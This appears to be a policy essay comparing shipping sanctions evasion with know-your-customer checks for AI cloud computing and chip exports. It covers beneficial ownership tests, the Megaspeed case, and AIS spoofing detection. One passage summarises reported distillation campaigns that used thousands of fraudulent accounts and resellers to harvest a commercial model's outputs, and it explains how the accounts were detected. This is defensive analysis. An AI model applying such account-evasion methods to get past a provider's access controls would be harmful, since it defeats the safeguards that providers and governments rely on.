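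Laundering a ship's identity is slow and expensive, and it works because the IMO issued numbers without establishing that each ship was real, that it had no earlier number, or that its documents were true. In another case documented by C4ADS, a tanker built in 1986 passed for a new one after a long refit, though anyone who had gone on board would have seen that it was old. Boling and colleagues wanted applicants to supply hull and engine numbers and photographs of the ship from every side, and to renew this information regularly.

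The December 2025 scheme adds verification by flag states. This should help, but the checking now depends partly on registries that treat flags as a source of income and have little reason to turn ships away. Any owner, operator or shipyard can still apply for a number free of charge, and then has a month to inform the flag state.

### What a cloud provider knows

A provider would normally hold the customer details that the 2024 Commerce Department proposal listed. Each is some evidence of identity.

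| Detail | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company name and registration | Some country's register has an entry for the company | Whether the person opening the account works there |
| Address | Where official post goes | Where the managers work, which matters for a headquarters test |
| Means of payment | A bank or card issuer has accepted somebody as a customer | Whether that somebody will use the chips |
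| E-mail and telephone | Someone answers there today | Almost everything else, if the mailbox is a free one |
| Internet address | The last network that the traffic passed through | Where the user is sitting |

The means of payment is probably the most useful entry, because the bank behind it is legally required to know its customer and the cloud provider can rely on that work. Payment accounts are also harder to obtain in large numbers than mailboxes. A wire transfer from a company's own account is much better evidence than a prepaid card.

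None of these details identifies a customer the way an IMO number identifies a ship. The customer supplies all of them except the internet address and can change any of them. No international body assigns numbers to cloud customers. More fundamentally, a ship's number is useful for enforcement because ships are expensive. A tanker costs tens of millions of dollars, so the owner of a blacklisted one has a strong reason to keep using it, and investigators can keep photographing it. A blacklisted cloud customer can abandon its company and register another for a few hundred dollars.

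Shipping companies and registered owners also have permanent numbers, which S&P Global issues on the IMO's behalf and which have been compulsory since 2009. The number stays with the company, but an owner who wants to escape its record can form a new company and get a new number. The companies behind the Alpha and the Uni Wealth had no history to check.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim worked out detailed know-your-customer rules for AI computing in 2023, after Microsoft and some AI researchers had suggested the idea. The rules would apply only to customers above a high threshold, which they proposed to set at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers could see from their billing meters when a customer was approaching the threshold and start the checks before the customer reached it.

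At that point the provider would build a file much like a bank's. It would include the company's proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number or equivalent, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would include full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and watch for use that did not fit the answer, such as a customer training models after saying it would only run already trained ones.

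Under Egan and Heim's proposal, cloud providers would report high-risk customers to the government. Suggested warning signs include being on a sanctions list or the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and requests for far more computing than the best current models need. They wanted the government to learn who was renting what and then write controls narrower than an outright ban on Chinese customers.

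The United States has adopted parts of Egan and Heim's proposal, but in a different order. The stalled 2024 proposal came closest to their customer file, though it listed fewer details. The November 2026 rule goes further than they did by restricting the service itself. The United States therefore restricts some customers without having introduced the general identity checks that were supposed to come first.

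The thresholds also differ in that Egan and Heim's would have counted total operations over time, whereas the November 2026 rule's is based on chip speed. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer with 758 H100s, roughly the current threshold, would need about two years to perform that many at 40% of peak speed. The 2026 rule therefore covers customers long before the 2023 scheme would have.

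### Fake accounts at AI laboratories

Companies that sell access to AI models have a harder time establishing who their customers are, because they have far more customers and each one spends less. These customers send requests to a model over the network and never rent a chip. Some laboratories have gone further than the law requires. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to be verified before they can use certain advanced models. A person has to present government identification from a supported country, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it extended its ban to any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve.

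These bans have not kept everyone out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Anthropic attributes the accounts to three Chinese developers, which it says were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

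| Developer | Exchanges | What gave the accounts away |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing; request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and network infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

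Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Much of the access came through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that the fake accounts had used most. A bigger campaign followed within two months. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026; Kanchwala, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale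 AI Theft*). The increase may partly reflect better detection, but the tighter checks did not stop the campaign.

The averages suggest why. Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges on 25,000 accounts come to about 26 per account per day, which is what a moderately busy programmer might use. Some accounts were surely used much more heavily than others, but a reviewer who opened a typical one would probably have seen nothing wrong, however carefully its file had been compiled. Features that accounts shared, or links to people whose employer was known, exposed the February campaigns. Such a connection is the same kind of slip as two tankers broadcasting one IMO number, except that Anthropic could look for it in its own records.

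All of this is Anthropic's account of its own customers, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It says industry partners corroborated some of the findings, but it has published none of the underlying records. Shipping investigators, by contrast, work mostly from satellite images and broadcasts that others can check.

The scale is also very different. Laundering the Kingsway took months, a shipyard and a deceived registry, and produced one usable identity, while a single reseller had more than 20,000 accounts. Identity checks at sign-up are worth doing because they can make each false account more expensive, but they will not stop false accounts on their own.

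### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Companies objected to the 2024 proposal mainly because of privacy and cost. On privacy, Egan and Heim argue that a provider can apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data or code, because it knows from the order the chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips are connected. They accept that the provider cannot easily verify what the computing is for.

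That answer covers what customers do on the machines but not the identity records the provider keeps. The home addresses and identity numbers of a few hundred company directors are worth stealing, and the directors may never have heard of the provider that holds them. Egan and Heim point out that companies already give this information to their banks, which makes it easy to collect, but the provider's records are one more copy that could be stolen.

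They argued that the cost would be manageable because a high threshold would affect only a handful of models and a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which could afford the work. That was a good argument in 2023, but it is weaker now because a fairly small company can own and rent out a cluster of 758 H100s. A pooled count would also require the operator to look into customers well below the threshold. The burden falls hardest on small firms, which have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a compliance team.

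The fake accounts show another problem with any threshold, because a customer can stay below it by appearing as many customers. Egan and Heim expected this and made providers responsible for recognising one entity behind several accounts. That work needs little new personal data. Payment details, timing and network records gave Anthropic much of what it needed, and providers already have these for billing and security. Providers could sensibly compare such records across all accounts and collect the full file, with home addresses and identity numbers, only for customers who rent computing on a large scale.

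The remaining worry is that foreign customers will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim thought that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would lose American providers market share and push China towards its own technology. The worry was serious under the 2024 proposal, which applied to American cloud services and their resellers, so a customer in Jakarta who disliked the questions could have gone to a local rival. It is less serious under the November 2026 rule, which applies according to the chips a provider uses and so covers the local rival too, although providers using Chinese chips still don't have to question their customers.

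### A permanent number for companies

A system like the IMO number can work for cloud computing if someone issues the identifiers, and finance already has a candidate in the Legal Entity Identifier. After the 2008 crisis, regulators found that they could not reliably tell which firms were on either side of a trade, and the G20 countries backed the identifier as a worldwide code. It has 20 characters and stays with a company when its name changes, and more than two million entities now have one. Issuers check each applicant against official registers and expect it to renew the entry every year, which is close to what Boling and colleagues wanted for ships.

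A provider could ask for this code from any company that rents more than, say, 100 advanced chips. This would cost the customer very little. Two accounts with the same code would belong to the same customer, whatever names they used, and two providers could compare codes without sharing customers' passports. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so the government would probably have to permit them first.

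The code would show when a company first obtained it. If a firm with a three-week-old code and no other business asks for 700 H100s, the provider has the same reason to hesitate that a registry had when two unknown companies presented the Alpha and the Uni Wealth. The code would not stop a company from setting up a new subsidiary with a new code, or reveal a parent that the applicant had concealed.

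## Tracing who owns and controls the customer

A tanker's entry in a shipping database lists several companies, but often not the beneficial owner, the person who takes the profit. The registered owner holds the legal title and appears on the flag state's certificate. The commercial manager finds cargoes and collects payment for carrying them. The technical manager supplies the crew, repairs the ship and is responsible for its safety. The beneficial owner may have set up the registered owner and hired both managers.

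Anyone can look up a ship's registered owner and managers by IMO number in Equasis, a free database set up by the European Commission and the French maritime authority. Analysts usually have to infer the beneficial owner.

The registered owner is rarely much help in tracing who controls a ship, because it is usually a company that owns only that ship. Shipping groups form a separate company for each vessel, often in the Marshall Islands or Liberia, so that creditors of one ship cannot easily claim the others. Honest owners do this as much as dishonest ones, so a company with one asset, no staff and a lawyer's address is normal in shipping, though it would look odd in most trades.

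The technical manager is a better lead. International safety rules make one named company responsible for running each ship safely, and that company needs people who know how to do it. An analyst lists the other ships it manages, then looks for companies that share its address, telephone number or officers. UK Finance describes a network, routed through Azerbaijan, that ran about 35 ageing tankers. Its organisers hid behind nominees, whom they installed as owners of a series of small ship management companies. Most of the nominees held Moldovan passports, and some belonged to the same extended families. But many of the companies could be linked to one another because their addresses traced back to a handful of apartments and commercial units.

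### Flags and the timing of changes

An owner can register a ship in a country it has no other connection to, an arrangement called a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, and most of those ships trade lawfully.

A false flag is different, because the operator claims a registration that the ship does not have. Some operators buy certificates from websites posing as the registry of a country, occasionally a landlocked one. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Finland, counted 113 tankers in Russia's shadow fleet that had used a false flag in the first nine months of 2025, about 13% of the fleet. The IMO database's count of 587 ships in December 2026 is wider, since it includes all types of ship. False flags make owners harder to trace because even a lax registry keeps a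 file on the owner that another government can ask to see, while a fake registry has no useful file to request.

Ships also change names, flags, managers and owners in ordinary trade, because people sell ships. Analysts become suspicious when several of these change at once, soon after a designation, and the new companies have no history. The Kingsway's return as the Shun Fa fitted this pattern, as did the Bella 1's sudden switch to a Russian flag. Analysts can miss an owner who expects to be listed and reorganises beforehand.

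### The arithmetic of the 50 Percent Rule

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends sanctions to unlisted companies, including new ones, based on who owns them. A company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Americans must then freeze its property and stop dealing with it. Until 2014, OFAC did not add up the stakes of different listed owners, so one of them had to reach 50% alone.

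If two sanctioned businessmen own 30% and 25% of a shipping company, the company is blocked because their combined stake is 55%, even if the two have never met. A company whose only sanctioned owner holds 49% is not blocked.

In a chain of companies, the checker starts at the top and decides whether each company is blocked before moving down. If a company is blocked, its whole stake in the next one counts; otherwise none of it does. Multiplying the percentages gives someone's share of the profits, but it can make a blocked company look unblocked, or the reverse.

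| Holdings | Listed persons' share of profits | Stake that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed persons own 30% and 25% of a company | 55% | 55% | Blocked |
| One listed person owns 49% of a company | 49% | 49% | Not blocked |
| A listed person owns 60% of A, which owns 60% of B | 36% of B | 60% | B is blocked |
| A listed person owns 49% of A and 10% of C; A owns 90% of C | 54.1% of C | 10% | C is not blocked |

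In the last row, the listed person receives 0.49 × 90% of C's profits through A and 10% directly, which is more than half. But A falls just short of being blocked, so its 90% stake in C doesn't count.

OFAC's 50% rule considers only ownership, not control. If a listed person cuts their stake in a company to 49%, the rule no longer covers it, even if they still choose the directors. OFAC does advise caution with such companies and can list them by name. It looked beyond shareholding in January 2019, when it lifted sanctions on the Russian aluminium group Rusal and its parent En+. The listed businessman Oleg Deripaska had agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to below 45%, and the deal capped his votes at 35% and required changes to the board. British and EU sanctions also cover companies that a listed person controls by other means. This catches more evasion but is harder to apply,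 because control is harder to measure than shareholding.

### Two American tests for chip buyers

In September 2025, BIS followed OFAC in extending its restrictions to any company that listed firms together owned 50% or more. Previously, the Entity List's restrictions on buying American technology covered a listed company's subsidiary only if BIS had listed the subsidiary too. Under the new affiliates rule, an exporter who knew that a listed firm held a stake in a company, but not how large it was, had to find out or apply for a licence.

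The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a subsidiary is again restricted only if its own name is on the list.

The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule suits cloud providers better than a count of ownership shares would, because it doesn't depend on a list and most Chinese AI companies aren't on one.

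| Test | What triggers it | Evasion it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | Listed persons together own 50% or more | Stakes just under half; shares in a relative's name; control through loans or contracts |
| BIS affiliates rule (suspended) | The same sum, for firms on the Entity List and some other lists | The same, and any Chinese company that is on no list |
| Headquarters and ultimate-parent test | The company at the top has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | A top company in Singapore with Chinese backers; control through loans or contracts |

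The headquarters test may also miss individual owners. BIS's wording refers to an "ultimate parent company", and a person has no headquarters. Read literally, the test would not cover a company incorporated and run in Singapore but owned outright by a Chinese businessman, although a government might argue that the real headquarters is wherever the businessman makes decisions.

All three tests are weak at detecting control without ownership. A nominee can hold shares for somebody else. A lender can finance all of a company's equipment and dictate terms. A single customer can agree to buy everything the company produces, which leaves the directors with little to decide. The shareholder register does not reveal any of these arrangements.

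BIS requires due diligence on control as well as ownership, so a provider is supposed to find a Chinese lender with real power over the customer. It is less clear what the provider should do next, because the licence requirement still depends on headquarters location.

### Megaspeed: the owners on paper

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia and its distributors needed to know who controlled Megaspeed before selling it chips, and Megaspeed needed to know who controlled its customers. The public evidence is mostly about who controlled Megaspeed.

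Megaspeed registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International. Bloomberg has described it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it took its current name in March 2023 and passed to a company called Huang Le Limited. The person Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, was managing director from March to November. That November a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's only shareholder. According to filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Swiftdata's director had joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks after taking up his post at Swiftdata.

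BIS published its headquarters test for chip exports in October 2023, and the test took effect on 17 November. A new parent and a new director within the same few weeks is the kind of change that analysts look for around a ship's designation. The timing doesn't prove motive, since companies reorganise for many reasons.

Megaspeed's total assets then rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion, according to *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026). Bloomberg has reported that the company's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and that Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

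At the end of 2023 the shareholder's interest, assets minus liabilities, was about $10 million, so nearly all of the next year's growth was financed by others, whether lenders, suppliers giving credit or customers paying in advance. A search for who controls the company that stops at the shareholder would miss these parties and identify only the source of a small part of its funding.

Swiftdata is also hard to find. In April 2026 it changed its registered address to a unit in Midview City, an office complex. When a Straits Times reporter visited in November, an interior design firm had been there for more than four years, and its co-founder said he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. All three companies have the same company secretary, which may explain why Swiftdata used the address. Auditors had given Megaspeed clean opinions in recent years, but an audit tests whether the accounts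 are fair and should not be taken as a check on who is behind the shareholder.

### Megaspeed: the Alibaba link

Megaspeed's strongest documented link to a large Chinese company is a pledge of assets, which a search for shareholders would not reveal. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites Malaysian corporate records of the pledge. Under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged some of its computing and network hardware and its intellectual property to Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), which Alibaba owns. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

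Culper Research, an American short-seller, went much further in a May report, alleging that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. The pledge does not show how much money changed hands, or for what. Both lenders and customers who have paid for a service in advance take security of this kind.

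Apex is the clearest example of the gap in the headquarters test. Its owner is a Chinese company, so from November 2023 an exporter needed a licence to send it advanced chips. Speedmatrix's parent and grandparent were both in Singapore, so on paper it could buy the same chips without one. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken over any advanced chips among the pledged equipment, that transfer would have needed a licence. But a creditor with a claim on the equipment can have a great deal of influence over the borrower without taking it.

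### Megaspeed: suspicion and reply

American officials have formally alleged less than much of the press coverage implies. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. BIS agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

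The statement describes Alice Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive when agents interviewed her in June 2025, but the filings list her as a director only until November 2023. If the statement and the filings are both right, she ran the company, or at least held a senior post in it, for more than a year and a half after she stopped being a director. Megaspeed says that she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now.

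On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. This low standard of proof allows BIS to act while the criminal case is unresolved.

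One suspicion is that chips went to China, which would have broken the export rules. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports the other suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access, which was generally legal before 19 November 2026.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors and review its compliance. The census would be good evidence of whether chips have gone missing, but no evidence of who controls the company.

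Governments in the region have not settled the matter either. Malaysia's trade ministry confirmed that Speedmatrix imports its own servers for data centres that it rents, but denied having cleared Megaspeed (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Singapore is investigating possible breaches of its own laws, and its prime minister said on 24 November that the inquiry was continuing (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*). Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so even if it found no breach of its own laws, that would not settle whether American controls were broken.

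Megaspeed's 2024 accounts record seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, and BIS named four of them in the listing. If Megaspeed still owns the other three, the suspended affiliates rule would have covered them, but an exporter checking their names against the list today would find no match.

### Chinese-owned companies in California

Megaspeed is visibly foreign, but CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies two buyers that look American. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) names them as RiCloud AI and Aivres, and notes that the US government has accused neither of wrongdoing.

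RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose and one of Nvidia's preferred partners. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that its parent is Yuxing InfoTech, a Chinese group listed in Hong Kong, and that Nvidia classes sales to RiCloud AI as domestic in its filings. Aivres used to be the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, and changed its name after BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. In shipping, a name change soon after a designation would prompt a check of everything else about the ship.

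CBS also found that some Chinese-owned American firms had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia. Selling a chip in California to a Californian company is not an export, whoever owns the buyer, so the headquarters test does not apply. The seller has to consider the test if the chip is then sent on to Malaysia, because that is an export.

The November 2026 rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempts companies headquartered "in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," the United States. Because of the "or", a firm headquartered in San Jose seems to qualify even if its parent is Chinese. BIS's older headquarters test also applies to the parent, so it should still catch a shipment to that firm's Malaysian data centre, but only if the exporter has traced the parent.

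Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, argues that most analysts would miss such firms because they only check the customer's name against sanctions lists. Some also treat an American address as proof of low risk. Kenyon sells compliance advice, but the criticism fits these two companies well.

Partial ownership is even harder to assess. On 4 December CBS reported that the Chinese government partly owns one of Nvidia's "core strategic partners" in South-East Asia, and that the partner works with four blacklisted Chinese entities (CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026)). A minority stake does not by itself give a company a Chinese ultimate parent. The seller has to judge whether the stake brings control, and it has an incentive to decide that it does not.

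### How well private firms check

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes a field experiment on whether firms that form companies for clients check who those clients are. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,400 e-mails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company and making clear that they wanted confidentiality. Under international standards, such firms should identify the people behind the companies they form, and the researchers checked whether the replies asked for certified identity documents.

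The researchers varied the e-mails at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the writer came from a small, rich country with little corruption. In others, the writer was a government procurement worker from a country with a reputation for corruption, or an Islamic charity worker from a country associated with terrorism. Some versions mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and one offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

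Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms replied less often to the possible terrorist and were less likely to offer that customer an anonymous company. Mentioning the rules or the penalties did not make firms more careful, and offering extra money made them much less careful. Most surprisingly, firms in classic tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

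The study recorded only what firms asked for by e-mail, and some might have insisted on documents before forming the company. It is also more than a decade old. A cloud provider renting out 758 H100s at over $1 million a month will check its customer more carefully than an agent earning a few hundred dollars from a company formation. But it also has far more to lose by turning the customer away, and the experiment suggests that the prospect of more money makes firms less careful.

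The tax-haven result is the most useful one for regulators. Under international pressure, those governments had begun licensing and inspecting their company agents, whereas American agents had little supervision. Supervision is the most plausible explanation for the difference, though the experiment did not vary it. Simply telling cloud providers to be "robust" is much like the e-mail that quoted the rules, which had no effect.

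### What company registers can show

A provider checking a customer's answer about ownership will usually start with a government register. The information it finds depends on where the customer registered.

**United States.** The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to close the gap that the experiment exposed. From January 2024, it required most small companies, around 32 million by the Treasury's estimate, to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In March 2025 the bureau exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. The database was never public, so cloud providers couldn't search it, but the exemption means that an American company hiding its owners no longer has to lie to the government and risk an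 investigator noticing. State registers are little help. Delaware's public entry for a company, for example, lists a registered agent but no owners.

Anyone can search Britain's company register for free to find people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or control it in some other way. Since November 2025 the registrar has been phasing in identity checks on these people and on directors. The checks confirm that a named person exists, but that person could still be a nominee.

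Singapore's register names companies' shareholders and directors. Companies must also record who controls them, but only the authorities can see that information. Since June 2025 the public has been able to see whether a director or shareholder is a nominee, but not for whom.

**The Marshall Islands and Liberia.** Companies there generally do not have to publish their owners, which is one reason why shipowners like them.

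The American change means that a Delaware company could now hide a Chinese-backed customer's ownership better than a London company could. CBS could still trace its two Californian firms through corporate filings and court records. RiCloud AI's parent is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish accounts, which left far more to find than a private parent would have.

### How much of the method carries over

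Ship analysts' methods work on cloud customers with little change. Swiftdata's address and shared company secretary were found through the same kind of search that linked the Azerbaijani front companies, and a ship analyst could put the dates of Megaspeed's reorganisation straight into a timeline. A provider can do most of this for a large customer in an afternoon, for the price of a few register extracts.

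Unlike ship analysts, providers can also question a customer and refuse service until it answers. Besides the names of its shareholders, they could ask a large customer who paid for its equipment, who has a claim on its assets, who can appoint or remove its directors, and whether a single buyer takes most of its output. These questions are meant to show who controls the customer, and providers can check some of the answers. The Apex pledge, for example, was in Malaysian records more than two years before BIS listed either company. Tracing Speedmatrix's owners led to Singapore companies, while tracing its creditors led to Alibaba.

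The weakness carries over to cloud computing, where it is probably worse. Shipping investigators who cannot prove who owns a tanker can still follow it, and governments can list it by IMO number whoever owns it. A provider that cannot establish who controls a customer has only the customer's conduct to go on. Finding a Chinese lender does not by itself show Chinese control, because Chinese banks and suppliers finance many ordinary Asian businesses. American law gives providers no percentage at which financing amounts to control, so two careful providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same pledge.

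The suspended affiliates rule's treatment of stakes of unknown size offers a partial remedy. BIS could apply the same principle to cloud customers above the threshold and presume that a licence is needed until the customer shows who controls it. Honest customers with complicated ownership structures would face some extra work, and a good forger would still get through. But the customer knows who controls it and the provider has to guess, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the customer.

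## Detecting false ship positions

Investigators can look into where a tanker has been even when nobody can prove who owns it. The main record of its movements is data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which the crew supplies.

AIS cannot verify messages, so any AIS set or cheap software-controlled radio can transmit under any ship's number (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, 2026). Faking the coordinates is no harder. According to SkyTruth (2023), an American non-profit that analyses satellite data, some transmitters have a built-in mode for this, which may be why false tracks have multiplied among tankers.

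A crew may also be unaware that its ship is broadcasting a false position, as on the MSC Antonia. Civilian GPS signals usually carry no proof of where they came from, so a stronger counterfeit signal can take over a ship's receiver. The AIS transponder then broadcasts whatever position the receiver gives it.

### Four causes of a strange track

| Cause | What a tracking map shows | What helps to tell it apart |
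|---|---|---|
| Silence: the crew switches AIS off, or no receiver is in range | The track stops and resumes later | Whether ships nearby stayed on the map |
| False position: someone on board sends invented coordinates | A ship where there is none | Neighbouring ships look normal, and satellite images show empty water |
| False identity: the ship sends another ship's number, or an invented one | The wrong name in the right place | Size, shape, IMO number and past voyages |
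| Outside interference: a transmitter elsewhere misleads GPS receivers | Many ships jump at once, often to the same spot | The neighbours jumped too |

One ship can use several of these deceptions. In April 2023 the New Konk, the North Korean fuel tanker that had earlier borrowed another ship's MMSI, stopped transmitting AIS signals. Ten days later its signals placed it off southern China, but satellite images showed that it had never moved, as Hastings, Hasani and Goh report in *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (2026).

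SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) describes how, on 5 July 2025, outside interference made the tanker Skipper's reported position circle an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. Within hours, the ship's operators had probably begun sending false positions of their own, which continued until 9 July and showed it heading towards Iraqi waters. TankerTrackers.com placed the ship at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July. Anyone who attributed the whole episode to interference, which is common in the Persian Gulf, would have missed that visit.

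Tracking data can even show a ship that doesn't exist. On 22 November 2026 a supertanker called Khat Shekan appeared on public tracking sites, and by the next day it had apparently sailed past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. It had no IMO number or earlier voyages, and analysts doubted that it existed, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). They suspected that Iran was showing how easily it could confuse the people watching the strait.

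### How software finds interference

Raymaker and colleagues designed a method for finding outside interference using only AIS data. It works in five steps:

1. The software sorts each ship's messages by time and removes duplicates. It also drops anything that never leaves a circle of 0.5 km radius, such as a shore station or a permanently moored ship.
2. A Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements, assumes that the ship will keep its speed and heading and predicts its next position. It then corrects its estimate using the position the ship actually reports, and predicts again. After a gap of more than seven minutes the filter starts afresh.
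3. The software marks a report as anomalous if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or lies on land more than about 1 km from the coast.
4. If at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous, the software records an episode. The episode ends after two hours without an anomaly.
5. For each episode, the software draws a line between the last good position before it and the first good position after it. Where lines from different ships cross close together, it marks a possible interference zone, and it keeps the zones that recur. It sets aside ships whose anomalies never coincide with anyone else's.

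The thresholds leave a wide margin for ships that report their true positions. Large merchant ships cruise well below 30 knots, and fast patrol boats sprint at about 45. Ordinary GPS errors reach a few hundred metres, far less than the 5 km threshold. The method found the same zones with that threshold set anywhere between 2 and 10 km.

Raymaker and colleagues applied the method to more than 367,000 vessels, using data from late November 2024 to early February 2025. It produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, and most lasted less than an hour. The episodes formed 31 zones, and at least 22 of these showed strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports corroborated the spoofing in 13 of the 22. Nobody had publicly reported spoofing in the other nine, but their patterns could hardly come from ships sailing normally. In the Gulf of Mexico, for example, the reported positions of almost 200 vessels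 jumped at the same time. The evidence was weaker for the remaining nine of the 31 zones.

Nobody can calculate an exact error rate because there is no record of where all these ships really were, but the indirect evidence is good. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one vessel in a thousand. Near Port Sudan, it found ships whose reported positions jumped onto a straight line in January 2025, months before the MSC Antonia's false track followed the same latitude to the fifth decimal place.

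*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) reached similar results with a simpler tool and later AIS reports, from December 2025 to February 2026. The tool looks for impossible jumps in ships' reported positions, then keeps only those in which at least two ships leave the same area, about 10 km in radius, and reappear within roughly 10 metres of each other. It found repeated events in the Baltic, the Black Sea, Murmansk and Haifa. The reported positions of ships around Haifa tended to jump to an airport in Jordan, as those of ships off Gaza had done a year earlier in the other study.

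SeaSpoofFinder also raises false alarms. Around Amsterdam it reports possible spoofing in a pattern that seems to repeat daily. Winkel and colleagues attribute this at least partly to data faults that move several ships' reported positions back to their departure port at the same time. The tool relies on shore stations with a range of about 200 km, so missing positions are also hard to interpret. Over three days in January it received no positions from a stretch of water near St Petersburg, about 25 km by 50 km, and it was unclear whether the cause was interference or poor reception.

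### Two tracks put through the checks

A tanker is sailing at 12 knots when its next AIS message, five minutes later, puts it 30 km away. To get there, it would have had to travel at 360 km an hour, or about 194 knots. A second tanker heads for a sanctioned terminal while its AIS shows it sailing towards a legitimate anchorage at a plausible 12 knots.

| Check | 30 km in five minutes | False track at 12 knots |
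|---|---|---|
| Speed above 60 knots | Fails, at 194 knots | Passes |
| More than 5 km from the prediction | Fails, by at least 28 km | Passes; messages are at most about 1.1 km apart |
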